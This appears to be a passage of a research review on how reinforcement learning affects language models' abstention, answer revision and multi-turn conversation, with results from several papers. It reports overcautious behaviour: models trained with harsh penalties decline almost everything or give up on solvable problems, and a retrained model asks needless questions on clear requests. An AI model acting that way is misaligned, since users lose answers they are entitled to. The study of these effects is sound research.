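Many developers use a training method called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of replies to the same problem. Training makes a reply more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below.

Suppose a model writes eight replies to the snowball problem. One gives the right answer, six give wrong answers and one asks a question. The average reward is 1/8, or 0.125. The right answer's reward is 0.875 above the average, while the question's reward is 0.125 below it, the same as each wrong answer's. Training therefore discourages the question as much as a wrong answer.

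This doesn't worsen the snowball problem, but standard RLVR uses only complete problems, so a question is never the best reply. The model also gets only one reply per problem. It can earn a reward by correcting itself before its final answer, but it gets no user objections to that answer and no second try. Any effect on conversations has to come from habits learned on complete problems that carry over to incomplete ones.

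### The expected score of a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about tests. If a model has a probability p of guessing right, a guess earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Guessing is therefore always better, however small p is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

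They propose taking points off for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t), which makes the expected score of an answer

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 60% sure can expect −0.6 and should say that it doesn't know. (The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

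Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on how developers choose between models and training methods, but RLVR uses the same scoring as a training reward, so the calculation applies to it directly. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested it by training a 1.5B Qwen model on school arithmetic. The model was right 70% of the time when it answered, so the formula predicts that it should start abstaining when the penalty for a wrong answer reaches about 0.7/0.3, or 2.3 points. With a penalty of about 2.9, it kept answering. With a penalty of about 9, two runs ended with the model saying "I don't know" to almost everything. The switch came at a somewhat higher penalty than predicted, possibly because the model became more accurate during training, which raises the predicted threshold. Penalizing wrong answers also carries a risk, since the harsher penalty made the model give up on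 problems it could mostly solve.

The argument applies only partly to conversations. A model that answers "I don't know" on a test gets no further chance to answer, but in a conversation it can ask the user for the missing fact. As with preference rewards, scoring the final result instead of the next reply can therefore favor asking, even when the grading measures only accuracy and mistakes carry no penalty. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out facts known only to the user, such as whether a question about phones means landlines.

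The argument also can't explain why a model would repeat an answer after feedback has shown that it was wrong. Repeating it is certain to score zero, so a model maximizing its expected score would try something else.

### Good solvers that revise poorly

In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models repeat wrong answers more after single-turn reinforcement learning. They gave models a problem and replied to each wrong answer with a message such as "try again". They then measured the share of "effective" answers, meaning those the model had not already given in that conversation.

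In one example, the model must find an unknown number X in a repeating pattern of letter values. Before reinforcement learning, the model answers 2, 0, −1, 1 and −1, so four of its five answers are effective. After single-turn training, it answers 2 five times with nearly identical reasoning, so only the first answer is effective.

The example also has a flaw. The first model gave the right answer, 1, on its fourth try but got no reward, probably because it wrote "X = 1" and the grader accepted only the number. After being told it was wrong, the model gave a different answer. The measure counts new answers whether or not they are better.

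The researchers compared publicly released models from before and after single-turn reinforcement learning. These are four of the pairs, all based on Qwen 2.5.

| Model size | Training method | Effective answers before | Effective answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | DAPO | 78.0% | 65.7% |
| 7B | PPO | 57.6% | 51.7% |
| 1.5B | Dr. GRPO | 38.0% | 15.4% |
| 0.5B | GRPO | 34.0% | 24.3% |

Over five turns, the change in the 32B model would mean a drop from about 3.9 different answers to 3.3. The smaller models often repeated themselves even before this training. The pairs differ in size and training data as well as method, so comparing them can't establish which method does the most harm.

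The researchers also trained their own model on single turns. In nearly 70% of the problems it got wrong five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer every time.

They explain the repetition by the way reinforcement learning concentrates a model's probability on a few answers. If q(y) is the probability of answer y, the chance that two independent answers match is

Σ q(y)²

A model that gives its most likely answer 60% of the time would give it five times in a row in 8% of conversations. At 93%, this rises to 70%. These figures show how much repetition to expect if the model ignores the user's feedback, but they don't explain why the feedback has so little effect. One likely reason is that single-turn training never rewards a model for using feedback.

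### Training with "try again"

The remedy is to add this feedback to training. The model gets up to five turns on an ordinary mathematics problem, and after each wrong answer it receives its earlier attempts and a request to try again. The conversation ends when the model answers correctly. This method doesn't require anyone to write hints or collect real conversations.

Because a model could succeed by guessing repeatedly, Liu, Wang and colleagues also tested a reward that halves with each extra turn. In their examples, a correct third answer earns 0.25. They combined this with a penalty for repetition,

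λ × (1 − number of different answers / number of turns)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. A model that gives two different answers in four turns loses half of λ. The shrinking reward cut the number of attempts by about 10% without lowering the success rate, and the share of effective answers rose from 80% to over 90% during training.

The table gives the share of problems from the training task that each model solved within five attempts.

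| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After single-turn training | After multi-turn training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3 | 53.9 | 64.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 10.9 | 74.8 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.8 | 86.7 | 92.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 52.3 | 79.7 | 88.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.4 | 85.1 | 93.0 |

Multi-turn training added between 5.5 and 10.9 points to the results of single-turn training. The paper's headline figure is a gain of up to 14%. Single-turn training had already produced a much larger improvement over the original models. Models trained this way revised their answers less but solved far more problems within five attempts because they were better at mathematics. Some of this improvement may also come from learning the required answer format, which the researchers suspect was a problem for the smallest model.

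Multi-turn training did not make first answers worse. The paper's main text reports a slight improvement, while its appendix describes all the trained models as similar on the first turn.

Gains on other subjects are harder to interpret. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, Qwen 2.5 3B fell from 75.2% to 66.8% after single-turn training, but reached 85.2% with multi-turn training instead. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that never repeats an answer will find the right one within five tries. The model may therefore have improved only by switching options more readily, without gaining knowledge.

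In this training, "try again" also always means that the last answer was wrong. Real users sometimes doubt correct answers, and the training gives the model no practice at keeping a correct answer when that happens. A model could learn to change its answer whenever a user asks, which would improve its score in training but make it do worse under the challenges described earlier.

### Training on incomplete problems

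In a conversation, a model has to notice when it can't yet answer, as well as revise wrong answers. *ICPO* found that standard RLVR makes models overconfident on incomplete requests, and tried to correct this while training Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5B and 7B parameters on mathematics.

They had DeepSeek-V3 remove one or two conditions from some training problems, which made them unsolvable. For complete problems, they kept the ordinary reward of 1 for a correct answer. For incomplete ones, DeepSeek-V3 classified each reply as one of the seven types used in the sharded experiment. A reply earned 1 if it asked one or more questions, discussed the problem, hedged or refused, and 0 if it attempted an answer.

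The share of replies that were not answer attempts rose by 93%. This is a relative increase, so a share of 20% would become about 39%. The table gives average scores on six single-turn mathematics tests and on a sharded version of GSM8K.

| Model | Single-turn average | Multi-turn score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 16.9 | 17.0 |
| with standard RLVR | 22.9 | 26.1 |
| with the altered reward | 23.0 | 32.8 |
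| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.7 | 35.4 |
| with standard RLVR | 37.8 | 47.2 |
| with the altered reward | 38.2 | 55.4 |

The altered reward raised multi-turn scores without lowering single-turn ones. The paper reports an average multi-turn improvement of about 75% over standard RLVR, but that figure matches its scores only when the comparison is with the models before either kind of training. The gains over standard RLVR are 26% for the smaller model and 17% for the larger one.

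*ICPO* also describes standard RLVR as impairing multi-turn conversation, but RLVR raised both models' multi-turn scores, by 9.1 and 11.8 points. The researchers attribute the gains to the models' better mathematics. RLVR may still have widened the gap between single-turn and multi-turn performance, but these scores can't show whether it did, because the single-turn tests use different and mostly much harder problems.

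The altered reward still covers only a single reply, so the model never practices a whole conversation. It does better in one anyway because the training problems now include some that it shouldn't answer. This suggests that the choice of problems accounts for part of the harm blamed on single-turn training. However, the reward is the same for a vague refusal as for a question that identifies the missing fact. The simulated user in the test supplies the next fact either way, but a real user might not know what to add.

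Several general methods for keeping a model's answers varied during training raised the 7B model's multi-turn score from 47.2 to between 47.7 and 51.6, so loss of variety may explain some of the difficulty. The altered reward, which rewards models for not answering incomplete problems, helped more, raising the score to 55.4.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found a similar effect in four models of up to 8B parameters. They told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, then trained them on competition mathematics. After training, none of the four declined to answer more than 2% of a set of unanswerable mathematics problems, and some models' rates of declining had fallen by more than 80%.

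When the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, three of the models declined between 73% and 90% of the unanswerable problems in the test set. The fourth, a 1.5B model specialized in mathematics, declined only 1%. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by up to five points. The models also learned to decline unanswerable factual questions, in one case 99% of them. But all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so the study can't show whether the models had started to decline factual questions they could have answered.

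### Whether the findings extend to frontier models

These retraining experiments used mathematics and small open models, mostly from the Qwen family. *DRIFT* (2026) notes that the benefit of a plain "try again" message varies by task and model family. No comparable before-and-after test exists for a frontier model, because developers don't release the versions from each stage of training.

Tests of finished models show that large ones are overconfident too. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the *Nature* version of their argument, Kalai and colleagues put 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) and told them how much credit they would get for abstaining. All four abstained more when that credit was higher, but not enough. Under scoring equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9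 points per mistake, each would have scored higher by never answering.

The researchers also had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. For GPT-5, with no scoring rule stated, accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, while the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject this change, although most users would probably welcome it. The result supports the argument about incentives, but it can't show that RLVR caused the overconfidence.

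Results from two of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models suggest that training can reduce guessing, and that training a model to reason doesn't force it to guess. On the same questions, o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini answered slightly fewer correctly but made far fewer errors, because it often abstained.

The refusal to revise is less evident in larger models. The reasoning models in the original sharded experiment did not lose an unusually large share of their scores, and the 70B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered its arithmetic more readily than the other models tested when challenged. However, that model was trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so its behavior is only indirect evidence about RLVR.

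The two habits may also respond differently to training on code. As Liu, Wang and colleagues point out, compilers and tests provide automatic feedback on a program, so developers can reward a model for fixing its mistakes over several attempts. A model can learn from failed tests to revise its code, but it is less likely to learn to ask about a missing requirement unless some training tasks leave requirements out and let it ask.

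## Whether multi-turn performance can be raised without losing single-turn performance

*ICPO* and the "try again" training both raised multi-turn scores without lowering single-turn scores, but only in small models and mostly on mathematics. They are partial evidence that developers don't have to choose between strong single replies and good conversations. One clear case of training that improved conversations without making single replies worse would be enough to show this, while a failed attempt would show only that the particular method has a drawback.

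### Using the model's own single-turn answers as a teacher

In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) use a model's better single-turn performance to train it for conversations. The original model reads the complete problem and teaches a copy of itself, which gets the same facts one turn at a time.

The training has two stages. In the first, the copy learns from example conversations about school arithmetic problems. The assistant in these examples puts off answering until the last fact arrives. Before then, it says that something is missing or, later in the conversation, asks for a specific fact. Its final reply is usually one of the model's own correct answers from CONCAT, where all the pieces come in one message.

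In the second stage, the copy holds a conversation and writes its own replies. The original model reads the CONCAT version and writes an answer. Both models then process that answer token by token, and at each step they give a probability for every possible next token. Training brings the copy's probabilities closer to the original's.

Suppose the answer to the snowball problem has reached "60 divided by". The original model has just read about the melting and gives "12" a 95% chance. The copy has an earlier "60 divided by 20" in its history and gives "12" only 50%. Training pushes that 50% towards 95%. The distance between the two sets of probabilities, p and q, is

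D = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m), where m = ½ (p + q)

KL again measures how far one distribution is from another, so D is zero when the two models' distributions are identical. This comparison gives the copy something to learn from at every token, while a reward for a correct final answer gives one number for a whole conversation.

The researchers trained five models with 3B to 14B parameters and tested them on 103 new problems, running each problem ten times. Each cell below gives the scores before and after training.

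| Model | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | SHARDED after, as a share of CONCAT before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.5 to 58.3 | 60.2 to 52.6 | 39.2 to 60.4 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.5 to 73.8 | 71.5 to 72.3 | 44.7 to 71.7 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84.2 to 83.6 | 85.0 to 82.6 | 58.9 to 78.7 | 93% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.9 to 79.5 | 82.2 to 77.8 | 54.4 to 77.1 | 94% |
| Phi-4 14B | 88.3 to 89.8 | 89.4 to 88.0 | 61.2 to 82.4 | 92% |

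The paper's headline figure of 92–100% of single-turn performance comes from the last column. Dividing by the original FULL score instead gives 93–99%, so the choice of baseline makes little difference here.

The single-turn scores of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen and Phi-4 changed by no more than 2.4 points. OLMo lost 3.4 points in FULL and 4.4 in CONCAT, and Llama 3.2 3B lost 4.2 and 7.6. The researchers suspect that the smallest model has too little spare capacity to learn the new behavior without losing some of the old. The confidence intervals before and after training overlap for every model, but they are about 9 to 14 points wide, so the test could easily miss a real loss of a few points. The single-turn tests also cover only the kind of arithmetic used in training, so they don't measure whether the models became worse at writing or lost factual knowledge.

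Learning to wait accounts for less than half of the improvement. The first stage raised Llama 3.1 8B's SHARDED score from 44.7 to 55.6, and the second raised it to 71.7. When the second stage used prewritten earlier replies instead of the model's own, the score reached only 60.0, so practicing with a history the model wrote itself seems to matter a great deal.

Some of the gain also comes from answering more often at the end. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B made no attempt in 22% of its conversations, even after it had all the facts. After training, this fell to 3%. The original model also answered incomplete problems too soon.

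The models' conversations improved without longer replies. After training, four of the five models wrote 17% to 33% fewer tokens per conversation over about the same number of turns, and Llama 3.2 3B wrote about as much as before.

The researchers also briefly trained the models further on database queries and tool commands, using 45 to 201 examples per task. Phi-4 rose from 38.5 to 82.2 on Database and from 29.9 to 89.0 on Actions. The Actions score is higher than the original model's 74.5 in FULL because the extra examples also taught the strict answer format, which the original often broke. Without single-turn scores after this extra training, it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from handling conversations better.

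### Rewarding replies that fit the complete problem

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, also use the original model's single-turn ability, but as part of a reward. They argue that models struggle in conversations mainly because they tend to continue their earlier reasoning, whether or not it is sound. They used GPT-4o to look for the causes of wrong final answers, and it traced at least 70% of those answers to earlier replies.

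In one of their examples, a user wants the total cost of John's physical therapy. John had 24 hours of it, and the last message gives the price as $125 an hour. In an earlier reply, the model had invented an insurance policy that covers 80%, so it answers $600. With the same history, the retrained model ignores the insurance and correctly answers $3,000.

The training collects conversations that went wrong on problems the model can usually solve in one message. The model writes several new versions of the last reply, and each gets the reward

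R = correctness + (1/8) × fit

Correctness is 1 or 0. Fit is the typical probability that the original model would assign to each token of the reply if it were given the complete problem in one message. If that probability is 0.9, a correct reply scores 1.11 and a wrong one 0.11. Correctness therefore affects the score much more than fit does, and fit mainly separates replies that are equally right or wrong.

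The researchers tested two kinds of conversation. In one, the user gives the facts gradually, as in the usual sharded test. In the other, the user starts with a complete problem that contains wrong figures and then corrects them. The scores are averages on arithmetic for four models with 3B to 7B parameters.

| Training on multi-turn conversations | Facts arrive gradually | User corrects wrong figures |
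|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 66.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 67.0 | 63.9 |
| DPO | 63.1 | 56.5 |
| Reward for correctness only | 72.2 | 76.8 |
| Reward for correctness and fit | 78.1 | 77.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on the last reply with an ordinary correctness reward. Adding fit contributed about six more points when the facts arrived gradually and less than one when the user made corrections. Fine-tuning and DPO helped when the facts arrived gradually but made the models worse at handling corrections.

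Single-turn mathematics scores changed by between −0.9% and +3.3%. On a very different task, summarizing long collections of documents, single-turn scores moved by less than one point. However, in a separate comparison using Llama 3.1 8B, the single-turn mathematics score fell from 78.2 to 75.4 while the multi-turn score rose from 44.3 to 65.4. Single-turn performance can therefore fall slightly, but by far less than multi-turn performance improves.

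Unlike this method, the abstention training in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL with Verifiable Accuracy* depends on teaching the model to wait. It starts with complete problems and then splits them into more pieces. Before either kind of training, Qwen 2.5 7B kept an average of 55% of its single-turn score on four sharded tasks. It kept 76% with the abstention training, 74% with the fit reward, and 77% with the fit reward plus an instruction to abstain. The averages are similar, but results on individual tasks differ, partly because the abstention training included code and the fit-reward training didn't. Waiting can't help when the user's first message looks complete but contains a mistake, because the model has no reason to wait. It answers, and then has to drop that answer when the correction comes.

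### Adding conversations to ordinary training data

A simpler remedy is to include more multi-turn conversations in the usual training stages. Graf and colleagues tried this on Olmo 3 7B. They took requests from its mostly single-turn training data and had GPT-4.1 write user messages to go before each one. Some of these messages reworded the request, as if the user were unhappy with the first reply, and others asked about related topics. Language models also wrote the assistant's replies.

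The researchers added these conversations to supervised fine-tuning or to preference training. In the table, Self again compares the model's replies with its own single-turn replies, so a score of 50 means no loss. IFEval checks whether a reply follows precise instructions, such as a word limit.

| Training of Olmo 3 7B | Self | AlpacaEval | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fine-tuning | 30.1 | 23.9 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
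| Further fine-tuning on 10,000 conversations | 42.9 | 25.1 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| Preference training without the conversations | 35.0 | 42.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| Preference training with 10,000 added | 41.2 | 43.8 | 81.5 | 68.3 |
| Preference training with 20,000 added | 44.2 | 44.7 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

The last row also includes conversations in which a model plays the user and reacts to the previous reply.

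Fine-tuning on 10,000 conversations raised the Self score by 12.8 points but lowered IFEval by 4.6 and MMLU by 5.3. This looks like a trade-off, although the third single-turn test, AlpacaEval, rose slightly. Checking only AlpacaEval would have missed the losses on the other two tests. The arithmetic-only checks in *Found in Conversation* could likewise miss losses on other single-turn tasks.

Adding the conversations to preference training raised the Self score by 6.2 to 9.2 points and left the single-turn scores almost unchanged. Graf and colleagues conjecture that the quality of the replies matters less in preference training than in fine-tuning. In fine-tuning, the model imitates each reply, including its weaknesses. In preference training, it learns from the difference between a better and a worse reply, such as one from GPT-4.1 and one from GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the better reply needn't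 be excellent. They recommend either adding conversations at the preference stage or using a very strong model to write them.

A lack of single-turn examples could explain the losses on IFEval and MMLU equally well, since a model can lose skills that its latest training data doesn't exercise. The fine-tuning experiment continued training on the new conversations, while the preference experiment mixed them into the full set of existing data, where 10,000 conversations made up less than 5%. Mixing the same conversations into the original fine-tuning data would help to separate the two explanations.

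None of these versions reached a Self score of 50, so the conversation still made the model's replies worse on average.

Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *ConsistentChat*, also report better results on single-turn and multi-turn tests after fine-tuning on about 15,000 generated conversations. On one benchmark, Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 5.7 to 8.1 out of 10 on single-turn tasks and from 5.8 to 8.4 on multi-turn tasks. But they started from the base model, which had not been trained to chat, so almost any reasonable chat data should have raised both scores. The developer's own chat version of Qwen 2.5 7B scored 7.6 for consistency with the conversation so far, compared with 7.3 for theirs. A larger Qwen model wrote the training conversations and judged the benchmark, and it may favor replies like its own. The experiment is useful for comparing chat datasets but provides little evidence about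 whether a trained chat model has to give up one skill to gain the other.

### Rewarding a reply for what happens next

*CollabLLM* changes the objective itself. It puts into practice the idea of scoring a reply by the conversation that follows. For each possible reply, GPT-4o-mini plays the user and continues the conversation for up to two more turns, three times over. Each simulated conversation gets the score

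success at the task − cost of length + judge's rating of the interaction

The length penalty grows with the number of tokens, up to a maximum of 1. The reward for a reply is the average of the three scores.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into tokens. The original Llama 3.1 8B writes it immediately, but also changes the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. Its program still fails after the user objects. The retrained model first asks which splitting method the user wants, and its program then passes every test. A judge that saw only the first replies scored the immediate program higher, but the question scored higher when the scoring was based on simulated conversations.

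The researchers compared the retrained model with the original and with a version of the original that had instructions to ask questions.

| Task over several turns | Original | Instructed to ask | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document writing (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code (% passing tests) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Mathematics (% correct) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

The paper reports an average relative improvement of 18.5% over the better of the two alternatives, with gains of 1.8 to 4 points. In another test, on document writing, rewards that accounted for future turns worked better than rewards for the immediate reply, even when both used the same mix of success, length and interaction. This supports the argument that scoring only the next reply is part of the problem.

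The researchers also ran a study in which 201 people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Compared with people who used the original model, those who used the retrained model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time. About 57% of them rated their document very good, compared with 39%. Ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of the retrained model rose.

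The improvement didn't carry over to sharded problems when Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested it. The *CollabLLM* version of Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly lower than the original on both code (21.4 against 22.3) and mathematics (43.3 against 44.3). Its single-turn scores were also lower, at 30.2 against 32.0 on code and 75.8 against 78.2 on mathematics. These differences are small, and the researchers were comparing *CollabLLM* with their own method. The result may be because the simulated user in a sharded test supplies every fact anyway, so asking good questions helps the model less than it would with a person who has to be prompted.

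### Changing the conversation instead of the model

Remedies that don't retrain the model can't damage its single-turn ability, but they have recovered less of the multi-turn loss in performance. In the original sharded experiment, ending the conversation with a message that repeated everything the user had said recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss. This remedy is unrealistic because software can't predict which of a real user's messages will be the last.

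Repeating all the earlier facts in every new message avoids that problem, but it recovered only about 18% of GPT-4o's loss, raising its score from 59.1 to 65.3, compared with 93.0 for the complete task. GPT-4o-mini recovered about 31%, rising from 50.4 to 61.8, compared with 86.8. Both methods leave the model's earlier guesses in the history alongside the repeated facts.

Rewriting the request and leaving out the old replies works better. The mediator described earlier recovered more than half of the loss, and Huang and colleagues recovered some accuracy on arithmetic by removing only the assistant's replies. Users can do something similar by asking the model to list everything they have told it and pasting the list into a new conversation. They should check the list first, because a model that has already lost track of the facts might leave one out.

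Telling a model to wait has mixed results. Chen, Wu and Leskovec instructed their five original models not to calculate an answer until the user had stated every value. OLMo 2 13B and Phi-4 gained about 7 points each in SHARDED, but the three smaller models lost between 5 and 13. They also had GPT-4o-mini decide at each turn whether the model had enough information to answer, which lowered all five models' scores. Retraining the same models raised their scores by about 20 points or more, so part of the difficulty is judging when the information is complete, which a model doesn't learn from an instruction.

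### Costs for the user

The retrained models in *Found in Conversation* usually give no answer until they have every fact. Waiting carries no penalty in a sharded arithmetic test, but a real user may not know the missing fact, or may prefer a rough estimate now. The researchers didn't test such users. When they tested a user who gave false figures and later corrected them, Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.5%, compared with 71.0% on the same 20 problems with a user who made no mistakes.

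There is little evidence on how many questions people will put up with. Participants in the *CollabLLM* study were paid $10 per conversation, had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant, and were told to reveal their notes gradually and answer its questions. The results therefore show that good questions can help someone who has already agreed to a long conversation, but they can't show how many people would give up after the second question.

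Even these participants complained about repetition. One said that the assistant instructed to ask questions "asked me the same questions over and over". Another had to repeat information to the retrained model. The published time savings imply that the instructed assistant took about 6% longer than the original, so asking more questions saved time only with the retrained model, which had learned which ones to ask.

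The retrained model still asked too often on a separate test of questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. On the ambiguous questions, it asked for clarification 53% of the time, up from 16% before training. On the clear ones, the share that it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%. Suppose that an unnecessary question is as bad as a missing one, and that a share p of users' requests are ambiguous. The training then improves the model's choices overall only if

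36.6 × p > 18.1 × (1 − p)

which means that p has to be above about 33%. For a user whose requests are nearly always clear, the original model would make the better choice more often.
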